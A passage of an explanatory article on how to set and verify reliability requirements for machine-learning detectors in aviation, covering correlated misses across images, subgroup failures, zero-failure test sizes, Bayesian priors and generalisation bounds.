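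Some of the disagreement may come from vocabulary. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that safety engineers and machine-learning researchers often define the key concepts of probability differently. Both kinds of evidence can also be required. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) assigns a learned function both a development assurance level and a failure probability, and reports that EASA considers an estimate of the probability necessary but not sufficient.

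### When all twelve images fail together

Pai concedes that the assumption that the images are independent is false. Like the images of the lorry on the runway, the 12 images show the same scene, so the detector tends to score them alike. At 30 knots, the aircraft moves only about 1.5 metres between images, and the sign grows by less than 30% in the camera's view over the 1.2 seconds.

Independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) makes it for systems such as facial recognition, where users upload the images and successive photographs may well show different people in different places. Successive images from a taxiing aircraft lack that variety.

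The same problem arises in research on self-driving cars. Tracking programs usually treat a detector's misses as independent. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that this is unrealistic for learned detectors, because whether they find an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In their example, a laser-based detector loses a car for three time steps, probably because the car is distant and dark surfaces absorb the laser light. If the tracker treats misses as independent, with a 5% chance each, three in a row reduce its estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%, although the car is still there. If the tracker allows for persistent misses, the estimate falls only to 87.5%. Modeling this persistence improved tracking with all three detectors they tested.

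For the sign detector, the simplest alternative to independence is that all 12 images succeed or fail together, so 12 images give no more protection than one. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the detector would then lose one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target rate. The binomial formula predicted a loss of one sign in 20,000.

Real detectors presumably fall in between, with some misses caused by flicker and others by conditions that last for the whole encounter. The 6-of-12 rule deals well with flicker but does not help with a sign that the detector never finds. Recall per image does not distinguish between these two kinds of miss, so a less safe detector can have much higher recall. For example, a detector that finds 999 of every 1,000 signs in all 12 images and the other sign in none has a recall of 99.9%, yet it loses five times as many signs as the target allows. A detector that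 misses every third image of every sign has a recall of only 67%, but it never loses a sign, because any 12 successive images contain only four misses.

A limit can also be set that holds however the misses are distributed. Losing a sign takes at least seven misses, and a detector with miss rate p produces 12p misses per sign on average, so it can lose at most 12p/7 of all signs. At p = 0.1, that is 17%, which is worse than when all 12 images fail together. To guarantee a loss rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴, p must be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ (a recall of 99.988%), roughly a thousandth of Pai's limit of 0.124. Pai's limit is so much higher mainly because it assumes that misses are independent.

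Rules that count consecutive misses have the same problem. In a driving scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the car's tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If each miss had an independent probability of 0.1, the chance that any given 14 images were all misses would be 10⁻¹⁴. That estimate is far too low for a car that is hard to see in all 14 images.

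### Setting a requirement and verifying it

Pai replies that the formula is for setting requirements and must not be used to verify them. The 90% recall is one of ten requirements. The first is the safety limit itself, which requires the average probability of failing to confirm a sign to be below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Testers have to check all ten with realistic, correlated images. A detector whose misses cluster could pass the recall requirement but would fail the safety limit.

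This is a fair defence of the whole list, but it leaves little need for the 90% figure in showing that the system is safe. Recall per image cannot show this on its own, and testers do not need it if they measure directly how many signs the system loses. The figure can still help engineers set a training goal and choose a confirmation rule during development. For instance, they can see from the formula that a 7-of-12 rule would not meet the target at a 10% miss rate, even under favourable assumptions.

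Pai also argues that any detector shown to meet the requirements will meet the safety target, because random misses are a middle case between a perfect detector and one that fails consistently. This is true of the first requirement, which restates the target, but not of the recall requirement, because a detector with 90% recall and clustered misses does worse than one with the same recall and random misses.

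Another of the ten requirements limits the share of misses to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. Pai describes this as the allowable proportion in each set of 12 images, so three misses in a set would exceed it. Even if its misses were independent, a detector with a 10% miss rate would exceed the limit at about one sign in nine, and the rule would still confirm nearly all of those signs. The limit makes more sense as an average over many signs.

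Direct verification takes a lot of test data because the tester has to count signs rather than images. At 12 images per sign, 100,000 test images cover only about 8,300 encounters. A detector at the limit would lose one or two signs in that many, which is too few to distinguish it reliably from one that loses signs twice as often. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. Pai's minimum of about 26,000 test samples also applies only if the samples are independent.

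### The earlier limit of 19%

In a 2024 study, Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image and required only five hits out of 12 to confirm a sign. According to Pai, they based the figure on the Poisson distribution with little justification and acknowledged that the binomial distribution would be more precise.

Requiring one hit fewer explains much of the gap between 19% and Pai's 12.4%, since the binomial formula allows a miss rate of about 17% for a 5-of-12 rule. At 19%, the chance of losing a sign is 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target. Using a Poisson distribution does not by itself explain the remaining difference, because it would have led to a stricter limit than the binomial formula. It suits events that are individually rare, which a 19% miss is not, and with the same average number of misses it would put the chance of losing a sign at about 2.5 × 10⁻³. The binomial result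 of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ matches the budget for a whole flight, before it is split between the two signs, but this may be a coincidence.

Pai's correction is worth making, but it matters much less than whether the images fail independently. Allowing a miss rate of 19% per image instead of 17% doubles the chance of losing a sign. Under Pai's rule, with a 10% miss rate, that chance is 2,000 times higher if all 12 images fail together than if they fail independently.

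## Why can two models with the same average accuracy carry different risks?

Two models with the same average accuracy can carry very different risks because average accuracy gives every error the same weight, however much harm the error could do. It also does not show whether the errors are scattered or all occur at the same airport, in the same light or with the same kind of object.

### When almost every image is empty

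Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a hazard on the runway. A model that always answers "clear" is right 99.99% of the time, but in a million images it misses all 100 hazards. Another model with the same accuracy might find all 100 hazards but raise 100 false alarms in the remaining 999,900 images.

A useful detector can have lower accuracy than a model that never reports anything. Suppose 100 of a million images contain a hazard. A detector that finds 99 of them and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 clear images makes one miss and about 1,000 false alarms, so its accuracy is 99.9%. The model that never reports anything misses all 100 hazards but has an accuracy of 99.99%, so a team that chose by accuracy alone would pick it.

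Developers can avoid this problem by measuring recall and false alarms separately. Rarity also affects training. If the loss function weights all images equally, learning to recognise something that appears in one image out of 10,000 barely reduces the loss. Developers can give the rare images more weight or show them to the model more often. They then have to set the threshold using a realistic mix of images, because a model trained on many hazards may report too many in service.

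### Ten small errors or one large one

Recall leaves out the empty images but still counts all misses equally, whether the detector overlooked a lorry in the middle of the runway or one parked beside it. Errors differ more clearly in models that predict engine wear, because their predictions can be wrong by any amount and in either direction. Such a model estimates how many more cycles (roughly, flights) an engine can run, and if it overestimates, maintenance comes too late.

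For a contest in 2008, NASA supplied data from simulated jet engines with growing faults. The organisers' blog, PHM Challenge (2008), gives the scoring rule. If d is the predicted number of remaining cycles minus the actual number, each engine adds a penalty of

e^(d/10) − 1 for a late prediction (d > 0)

e^(−d/13) − 1 for an early prediction (d < 0)

A perfect set of predictions scores zero. NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge* explains that the scoring is asymmetric because predicting a failure too soon is better than predicting it too late.

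If the predictions for ten engines are each 10 cycles late, the mean error is 10 cycles and the score is about 17. If nine predictions are exact and the tenth is 100 cycles late, the mean error is still 10 cycles, but the score is about 22,000, because every additional 10 cycles of lateness multiplies the penalty by about 2.7. For early errors of the same sizes, the two scores would be about 12 and 2,200.

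The rule became a common measure. Ramasso and Saxena found it in ten of the 40 publications they reviewed for *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, and *FedCMAPSS* (2026) still uses it alongside the more familiar root-mean-square error. The root-mean-square error squares the errors before averaging them, so a single large error raises it sharply. It is 10 for the first set of engines and about 32 for the second. But it gives early and late predictions the same weight. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat-aircraft engines, criticizes this because a late prediction can lead to a failure in flight, while an early one only wastes parts and money.

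The scoring rule determines how much worse the single large error is. The PHM Society's *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge* (2025) squares the error, doubles the penalty for late predictions and increases the penalty as the maintenance event approaches. For engines with equal remaining life, this rule penalizes one prediction 100 cycles late ten times as much as ten predictions 10 cycles late combined. The 2008 rule penalizes it nearly 1,300 times as much.

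Neither ratio measures actual harm. An engine in the 2008 data "fails" when it reaches a limit for safe operation, which the organisers compare to reaching the wear bars on a tyre. A steep penalty also lets one odd engine decide which model looks best, so *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) recommends checking the ordinary error measures too. Still, a safety assessor would want to know about the engine whose predicted failure came 100 cycles late, which the mean error does not show.

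### How bias concentrates errors

Training adjusts a model to lower a loss function computed on the training images. A condition that never appears in those images adds nothing to the loss, so training does not adjust the model to handle it. The model may still work if the new condition looks enough like the familiar ones, but developers cannot assume that it will.

A model can also learn to depend on a cue that happens to work in the training images. If most aircraft in those images appear against the sky, a small dark spot on a smooth, bright background reliably indicates an aircraft. The cue fails when an aircraft is below the horizon, in front of fields and houses. Measured recall will still be high if most aircraft in the test images also appear against the sky.

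Models tend to do worse on rare types of object because those types make up a small share of the data. If an old design makes up 1% of the signs, a model that misses every sign of that design loses only one percentage point of recall. Developers can often raise recall more by improving detection of the other 99%.

Wrong labels do the most damage when they all err in the same direction, because random errors partly cancel out. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), Chigot, Wilson and colleagues at Airbus and the University of Toulouse labelled real runway images automatically from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway. They warn that poor calibration or cloud can make such labels wrong. If a tilted camera shifted every label to the left, the model would learn to place runways too far left. Test labels from the same camera would be shifted too, so the model would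 appear accurate.

Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) created *LARD 2.0*, a public collection of artificial runway images, starting from an open database that usually placed runway corners a few metres from their true positions. That error made the labels unusable, so they had to work out new coordinates for each image source.

The effect of concentrated errors can be calculated for the No Entry signs in Pai's example, where the system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of 12 images. Suppose 1% of signs are hard to detect, perhaps because they are badly faded, and the detector misses these in 90% of images and the others in about 9.2%. The overall miss rate is still 10%, since 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.092 ≈ 0.1. But the system misses nearly all the hard-to-detect signs, because a detector that finds a sign in one image out of ten will hardly ever find it in six out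 of 12.

| Miss rate per image, ordinary signs | Miss rate per image, faded signs | Overall recall per image | Signs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 9.2% | 90% | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 4.1% | 90% | 95% | 1 in 100 |
| 0% | 90% | 99.1% | 1 in 100 |

The limit in Pai's example is one lost sign in 5,000. The first detector meets it, while the second, with the same recall, loses signs at 50 times the limit. The last two rows are more worrying for developers, who could halve the overall miss rate, or even eliminate every miss on ordinary signs, and still have a system that loses just as many signs. With the detector in the second row, the system would meet the limit only if fewer than about one sign in 5,800 were faded.

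These figures again assume that misses on the same kind of sign are independent. If the misses cluster, the system will lose more of the ordinary signs too.

### Day and night, sky and ground

Measurements on real detectors show gaps of this kind. Chigot and colleagues trained the same type of runway detector on different sets of images, then tested each version on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight airports absent from all the training sets. They measured average precision (AP) on a scale from 0 to 100. AP is higher when a detector finds more of the runways, reports fewer false ones and draws tighter boxes around them, so an AP of 15 does not mean that the detector found 15% of the runways.

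| Training images | AP by day | AP at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, all by day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 simulated, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both sets, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The first two detectors perform almost equally by day, but the one trained only on daytime images does far worse at night. In the study's example night image, it misses the runway that the others find. With only eight airports, a difference of one or two points means little, but the drop from 58.6 to 15.2 is far larger.

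How often a detector misses a runway can also depend on the aircraft's position. Bougacha and colleagues generated about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports, using three sources of satellite imagery and two flight simulators, and reserved roughly half of the airports for testing. The operating domain is a cone of normal approach positions and angles in front of each runway. They trained one detector to report a runway only when the aircraft was inside its cone, and another to report it also when the aircraft was slightly outside. Of the 8,178 test runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside the cone, the first detector found 4,632 (57%) and the second found 7,808 (95%).

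Yet on the study's preferred average score, the two detectors are nearly level, at 0.688 and 0.698. The score is designed to be lenient near the boundary. Of the runways there, it counts only those that give the detector the best result, chosen after the detector has run. This is a sensible way to compare models that only need to work inside the boundary, but it would be a poor way to judge what happens when a gust pushes an aircraft just outside it.

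The look of the images can matter as much as their content. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Chigot and colleagues' simulation-only detector, which used X-Plane 12, did well on real daytime photographs. They suggest that earlier training on a large set of everyday photographs helped. Bougacha and colleagues included only good weather, partly because some of their sources cannot show other conditions, so their results don't show how detectors perform in fog or rain.

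The parts of the runway that a detector can see change with distance. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, studied real approaches from six kilometres before the runway to one kilometre past its threshold. Close to the runway, the near corners drop out of the picture, so a system that calculates the aircraft's position from the corners can lose them when the aircraft is nearest the ground. In the training images, 85% of the corners were visible, compared with 94% of the runway's lines, so the study's detector reports lines as well.

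The distance at which a detector can pick up another aircraft depends on the aircraft's type, because a smaller aircraft must be closer to cover the minimum number of pixels the detector needs. In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) tested a camera-based collision avoidance system for drones. They estimate that its detector needs about 14 pixels to track an aircraft with 95% probability, so it should pick up a small six-rotor drone at 287 metres and a larger fixed-wing drone at 525 metres. The larger drone flew faster, so in a head-on encounter either distance leaves 13 to 14 seconds before a collision. A drone half the size of the small one and flying at the same speed would leave about seven seconds.

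Kapoor and colleagues also simulated 12,000 encounters in ten combinations of weather and light. Without the avoidance system, every one of them would have brought the two aircraft dangerously close. The table divides the same 12,000 encounters in two ways:

| Encounters | Number | Still dangerously close with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 4,000 | 55% |
| Overtaking | 4,000 | 44% |
| Crossing | 4,000 | 52% |
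| Other aircraft above the horizon | 6,000 | 10% |
| Other aircraft below the horizon | 6,000 | 91% |

Real flights showed a similar pattern. Dangerous encounters occurred in none of the six flights above the horizon and four of the six below it. Twelve flights is a small sample, but if the horizon made no difference, the chance of all four falling below it would be only about 3%. These results are for the whole system, so a poor estimate of distance or a late turn could also have contributed. Kapoor and colleagues mainly blame the detector, which fails to keep track of an aircraft when the background changes quickly. They attribute this failure to shortcuts the detector learned from its training data.

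The same paper's abstract says the system consistently keeps aircraft apart across diverse scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with 5,466 failures in 6,000 encounters. The paper does acknowledge the weakness later.

### Looking for the weak subgroup

To find such weaknesses, developers label each test encounter with conditions from the description of the operating domain, such as light, weather, distance, airport and type of object. They calculate the loss rate for each condition and then for combinations, since a detector may handle rain and dusk separately but fail in rain at dusk. They report the loss rate of the worst subgroup next to the average, improve the training data for that subgroup and test again on new images.

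Some conditions, such as fog, vary in degree. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), which studies detecting drones from the ground, varies the density of artificial fog by changing a single number, the scattering coefficient. Such a test can show the density at which a detector begins to fail, which is more useful to an operator than one average figure for fog.

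Finding a model's weak spot depends on how the test cases are divided. If Kapoor and colleagues had sorted their encounters only by direction of approach, they would have seen failure rates between 44% and 55% and no obvious weak spot. They compared positions above and below the horizon because they already knew their detector could be sensitive to that difference.

Intuition is also unreliable for deciding how to divide the data. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that its road-sign system had its highest miss rate by day, at 0.67% in 145,412 daytime recordings. The study suggests that bright light reveals cluttered backgrounds that signs blend into, and that cars drive faster by day, which leaves less time to see each sign. In bad weather, cars slow down and the cameras capture more images of each sign. A taxiing aircraft can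 also slow down in bad weather, but an aircraft on approach has to keep its speed up even in fog.

A safety target averaged over a fleet can be met even if the model does badly in one subgroup, but a test average predicts the fleet's loss rate only if the test contains the same mix of conditions as real operations. The collision avoidance system failed in 51% of simulated encounters because half of them were below the horizon. If nine in ten were above it, the same system would fail in about 18%, and if nine in ten were below it, in about 83%. With separate failure rates for each subgroup, an operator can calculate the average for its own routes.

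Small subgroups make those separate figures unreliable. Fritsch and colleagues at Airbus tested on 683 images, but these came from only 38 approaches at ten airports, fewer than four per airport on average. If one approach in ten took place at night, the night result would come from about four flights.

Combining conditions makes the groups smaller still. Five kinds of light, five of weather, four distances and ten types of airport make 1,000 combinations. Even 10,000 test encounters would average only ten per combination, and many of the rare combinations would probably have none.

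When testers have only a few signs from each subgroup, chance plays a large part in which subgroup looks worst. Suppose a detector loses 5% of signs in each of 50 subgroups, and testers have 20 signs from each. There is about a 55% chance that at least one subgroup will show a loss rate of 20% or more, even though all 50 are equally good. Overlooking a weak subgroup is more dangerous, and a subgroup with a true loss rate of 10% has about one chance in eight of showing no losses in 20 signs. Testers should therefore report the number of encounters behind each figure and retest an apparently weak subgroup on new data before drawing conclusions.

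With 100 independent images of a subgroup, Pai's formula for the size of a test set guarantees only that the measured miss rate is within about 20 percentage points of the true one, with a one in 1,000 risk of being wrong. If the measured miss rate is 10%, the true rate could be about 30%. For a kind of sign that makes up 1% of all signs, testers would need about 2.6 million representative images to get Pai's minimum of about 26,000 images of that sign. Pai describes the formula as pessimistic, and other methods need fewer images.

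Subgroup testing cannot find a weakness in a condition that nobody has labelled. If wet pavement isn't labelled, for example, the misses caused by its glare will be spread over several subgroups and slightly raise the miss rate in each. Developers can instead collect the misses and look for what they have in common. This may well reveal wet pavement as the common factor, but only if the test set contains enough of those misses to form a pattern.

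Some test sets have no images of certain conditions. *LRDDv2* (2025), which introduces a set of long-range drone images, lists several earlier public sets that leave out changes in weather or lighting, or drones partly hidden behind something. One has 6,891 images in varied light but no variation in weather, so developers will not find a weakness in rain however carefully they divide up the set.

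### Would more data solve the problem?

Many developers would say that a weak subgroup is just a gap in the data and that filling the gap removes the weakness, and the evidence partly supports them. Training on simulated night images raised the runway detector's AP at night from 15 to 43, even with no real night images in the training data. Labelled examples from just outside the approach cone raised the detection rate for near-boundary runways from 57% to 95%. Bougacha and colleagues also got their best average results by training on all five image sources together.

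Training a detector on new data can make it worse under other conditions, but the effect in these studies was small. When Chigot and colleagues replaced half of the simulated daytime images with night ones, the detector trained only on simulated images scored about 1.5 points lower by day, a drop that may be due to chance. When the training data also included real images, the daytime result improved slightly.

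However, these gains all came from adding data for a weakness that the developers already knew about. Collecting more data without targeting a weakness mostly adds ordinary cases. If fresh snow with a low sun occurs in one landing in 10,000, it would appear only about 100 times in a million recorded landings. A larger dataset could therefore raise average recall while leaving the rare losses almost unchanged, as in the last rows of the sign example.

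A gap can also shrink without closing, as even the best detector trained on mixed images scored about 24 points lower at night than by day. Simulated images help only as far as they resemble real ones. The detector trained only on X-Plane images failed on images from other sources, which shows that a model can learn the peculiarities of a simulator.

Improving the quality of a dataset can reduce its variety. Bougacha and colleagues discarded images with badly degraded or missing runway markings because the defects came from faults in the satellite imagery. That was reasonable, but a team that applied the same filter to photographs from a real aircraft would remove the runways whose paint has actually worn off.

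Testing is harder to improve than training. Bougacha and colleagues needed only 15 to 40 hours on standard computers to generate the images for each source. But to check that a detector works in real snow against a low sun, someone has to fly in those conditions with a camera. Chigot and colleagues point out that collecting data outside normal conditions can be dangerous and heavily regulated, so real test images are hardest to get for the conditions in which a detector most needs testing.

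## How many trials does it take to bound a rare error?

Testers who see no failure in n independent trials can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 3/n. They need about 15,000 signs in a row without a loss to show that the No Entry sign detector loses fewer than one sign in 5,000, and about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show that such failures happen less than once in a billion hours.

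The bound takes one line of algebra. If the detector loses each sign with probability p, it finds n signs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls as p rises, and the bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, a detector exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20. This does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how many of the detectors tested are bad.

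The table applies the bound to the sign detector, with two signs per flight, and to the target for catastrophic failures:

| Limit | Trials without a failure | What this takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign (minor) | 15,000 signs | 7,500 flights |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ per sign (major) | 1.5 million signs | 750,000 flights |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ per sign (hazardous) | 150 million signs | 75 million flights |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (catastrophic) | 3 billion hours | 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |

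Ten aircraft making three flights a day could complete the first test in about eight months. Even a large airline fleet that has carried the system for decades could not complete the last test.

Good detectors can also fail the test. One that misses one sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of detecting 15,000 in a row. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector needs a miss rate about 28 times lower than the limit.

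### What one lost sign does to the bound

If the detector misses one of the 15,000 signs, the bound rises from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the test no longer meets the limit. The calculation is the same as before, except that the bound is now the value of p at which the chance of at most one miss is 5%.

| Signs lost | Bound after 15,000 signs | Signs needed to show 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,000 |
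| 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 23,700 |
| 2 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 31,500 |
| 5 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 52,600 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 84,800 |

One loss therefore adds about 8,700 signs to the test, which is inconvenient but manageable. For a catastrophic failure condition, one event would add about 1.7 billion flight hours.

Testers have to decide before the test how many losses they will allow. Suppose they plan for 15,000 signs, the detector loses one, and they extend the test to 23,700 signs, passing the detector if it loses no more. A detector whose error rate is exactly at the limit can now pass either by losing none of the first 15,000 signs or by losing one of them and none of the rest. This raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%, and each further extension would raise it again.

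### The impossibility arguments of 1993

Two 1993 papers used this kind of arithmetic to argue that testing cannot establish the reliability aviation requires of its most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

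Developers who repair each fault they find could try to extrapolate from the resulting drop in failure probability. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending that trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation also assumes that the trend continues far beyond what the experiment observed.

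To show that redundant programs fail together rarely enough, testers would have to observe them for as long as a single ultra-reliable program, because they can't assume that the programs fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each is wrong once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two or more will be wrong together about three times in 10¹² executions, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution per second. Without independence, the rate could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

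Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and run quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough to expect one failure at their target rate. They set such systems aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. A sign detector is closer to the exception because it encounters a sign only about once every two flight hours. Three billion flight hours would include 1.5 billion encounters, which one computer could process in under five years at a tenth of a second each. But the test would require 1.5 billion realistic encounters, almost certainly from a simulator.

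Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also examined evidence from good engineering practice and from combining different methods. They concluded that even the combined evidence would fall short of what some applications require, often by several orders of magnitude. Society could then use such a system with limited confidence, refuse to use it, or openly accept a less strict requirement at first.

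Later writers often cite this paper for a fixed limit on what anyone can show, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny setting one, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is feasible. They note that others have cited similar arguments to defend certification without numbers, on the grounds that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ anyway. Littlewood and Strigini would rather state how much confidence the evidence supports, even if the answer is embarrassing.

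The 1993 arguments still hold for testing alone. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise accepts that tests can bound a failure rate, but finds the bound too high in practice for critical systems such as avionics. For learned detectors with lenient targets, testing can give a low enough bound, as the first row of the table shows.

### What prior evidence can add

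The zero-failure bound uses only the test results, but an assessor also knows how the detector's developers built it and how similar detectors have performed. With Bayesian inference, the assessor can express this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as results come in. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior's details.

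In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the method as updating every prior consistent with those beliefs and taking the worst result.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the sign detector loses at most one sign in 100,000, and has no other relevant knowledge. The worst prior puts that 90% at exactly 10⁻⁵. It puts the remaining 10% just above the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, where an unacceptable detector is hardest to expose. After n signs without a loss, the odds that the detector meets the limit are

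(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^(0.00019 n)

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 3,900 signs. That is roughly a quarter of the 15,000 that testers would need with no prior evidence. (The two kinds of 95% are not quite the same, because this one is a probability that the detector is good enough.)

The saving depends almost entirely on the initial belief. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 15,500 signs and saves nothing, while one who starts at 95% needs no test. For the catastrophic target, an assessor who is 90% sure that the rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour still needs about 830 million hours, which would take the fleet of 1,000 aircraft 277 years instead of 1,000 years.

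It is hard to say what would justify starting at 90%. For ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini treat good development practice as evidence that a program may have no faults at all, rather than that it has a particular low failure rate. They complain that engineers have collected little data on how well such practices work. The argument that a program may be free of faults gives little support to a learned detector, since nobody expects it to be right about every image. Its developers would need a record of similar detectors that performed well in service, and there are few of those.

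Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how much a small doubt about an aircraft's safety matters. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of up to about 10⁻³ per flight, and making the safer types even safer would hardly reduce it because nearly all of the risk comes from the other 10%.

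Safe operation reduces this risk. A type with an accident probability of 10⁻² per flight would almost certainly have crashed within 1,000 flights, but one with a probability of 10⁻³ might not have, so a cautious assessor must still allow for that rate. If the assessor always assumes the most damaging rate for the doubtful 10%, the risk is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ after 1,000 safe flights and comes close to 10⁻⁷ only after about a million.

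The people on those early flights bear the extra risk, which is why Strigini values "backup claims". An assessor might argue that even if the claim of 10⁻⁷ is wrong, the accident probability is no worse than 10⁻⁴. If the assessor has 10% doubt about the main claim, the backup would cut the initial risk to about 10⁻⁵. It stops helping after roughly 10,000 safe flights, because by then the flights themselves support a similar bound. For a sign detector, the backup could be evidence that pilots normally see the signs themselves.

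Operators can also start with a small fleet and expand the system's use in stages as it builds a record of safe operation. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe earlier work by Bishop and colleagues on this approach, called "confidence bootstrapping", in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Expanding in stages limits the harm if the prior was too optimistic, but the early stages still rely on that prior.

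The records also need to show which kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad study software that decides whether to intervene in an automated car's driving. Some logs record that the software failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. An airline that logged only "detector error" might have the same problem.

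### What 26,393 images would show

Pai calculates a test size of 26,393 images, but this number concerns the average miss rate per image. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average measured on independent samples is likely to be from the true average:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest error that testers will tolerate in the measured rate, and δ is the risk they accept of a larger one. Pai sets δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.012, half the gap between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124. If testers measure a miss rate of 0.1 on 26,393 independent images, they can be fairly sure that the true rate is below 0.112.

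That conclusion is correct, but it does not limit how many signs the detector loses, because that number also depends on whether the misses fall on the same signs.

The need for independent images also makes this test more work than it looks. To get 26,393 independent images, testers would have to visit about that many signs and use one image from each. If they recorded the whole encounter each time, they could count lost signs directly. If the model lost no more than one of the 26,393 signs, they would have shown with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. That would meet the safety limit directly, without any assumption about how misses cluster within an encounter.

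However, Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to measuring the loss rate. It holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it does not use the fact that the frequency of a rare event varies little between large samples. Measuring the loss rate to within 10⁻⁴ at the same risk requires 380 million signs by this formula. A zero-failure test would need only about 35,000 signs to show with 99.9% confidence that the rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴. Even for the miss rate per image, the normal approximation that Pai mentions as an alternative needs only about 6,800 independent images.

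### Bounds that start from the training data

A test set has to be separate from the training images because the model has already adjusted to those. Generalisation bounds are meant to make the training images usable for estimating error on new images, by limiting the gap between the model's error on the two. EASA asks developers for such bounds.

The simplest kind applies Hoeffding's inequality to every model that training could have produced. If there are N of them, then with probability 1 − δ the gap for each one is at most

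√( ln(2N/δ) ÷ 2n )

For a network with 1,000 adjustable 32-bit numbers, trained on a million independent images, the gap is at most about 10.5 percentage points when δ is 0.001. With a million such numbers, the formula gives a bound of 333 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Researchers have found subtler measures of a network's complexity, but the error of large networks remains difficult to bound.

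In MLEAP, an EU-funded project for EASA, Airbus Protect and two French partners tried several of these bounds on aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones. *MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, reports precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive results for deep networks, the type that most image detectors use. It also warns that some measures based on the size of a network's internal numbers correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who chose the model with the better value could get the one that generalises worse.

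Since the bounds rest on assumptions about data quality, Galibert and colleagues recommend other evidence alongside them, including statistical tests, simulated scenarios and a close look at the errors. They ask what 95% accuracy means and how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed. A generalisation bound cannot answer these questions because, like accuracy, it concerns an average. Even the 10.5 points for the small network above would be far too coarse to assess a loss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

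### A proposed certificate for 10⁻⁹

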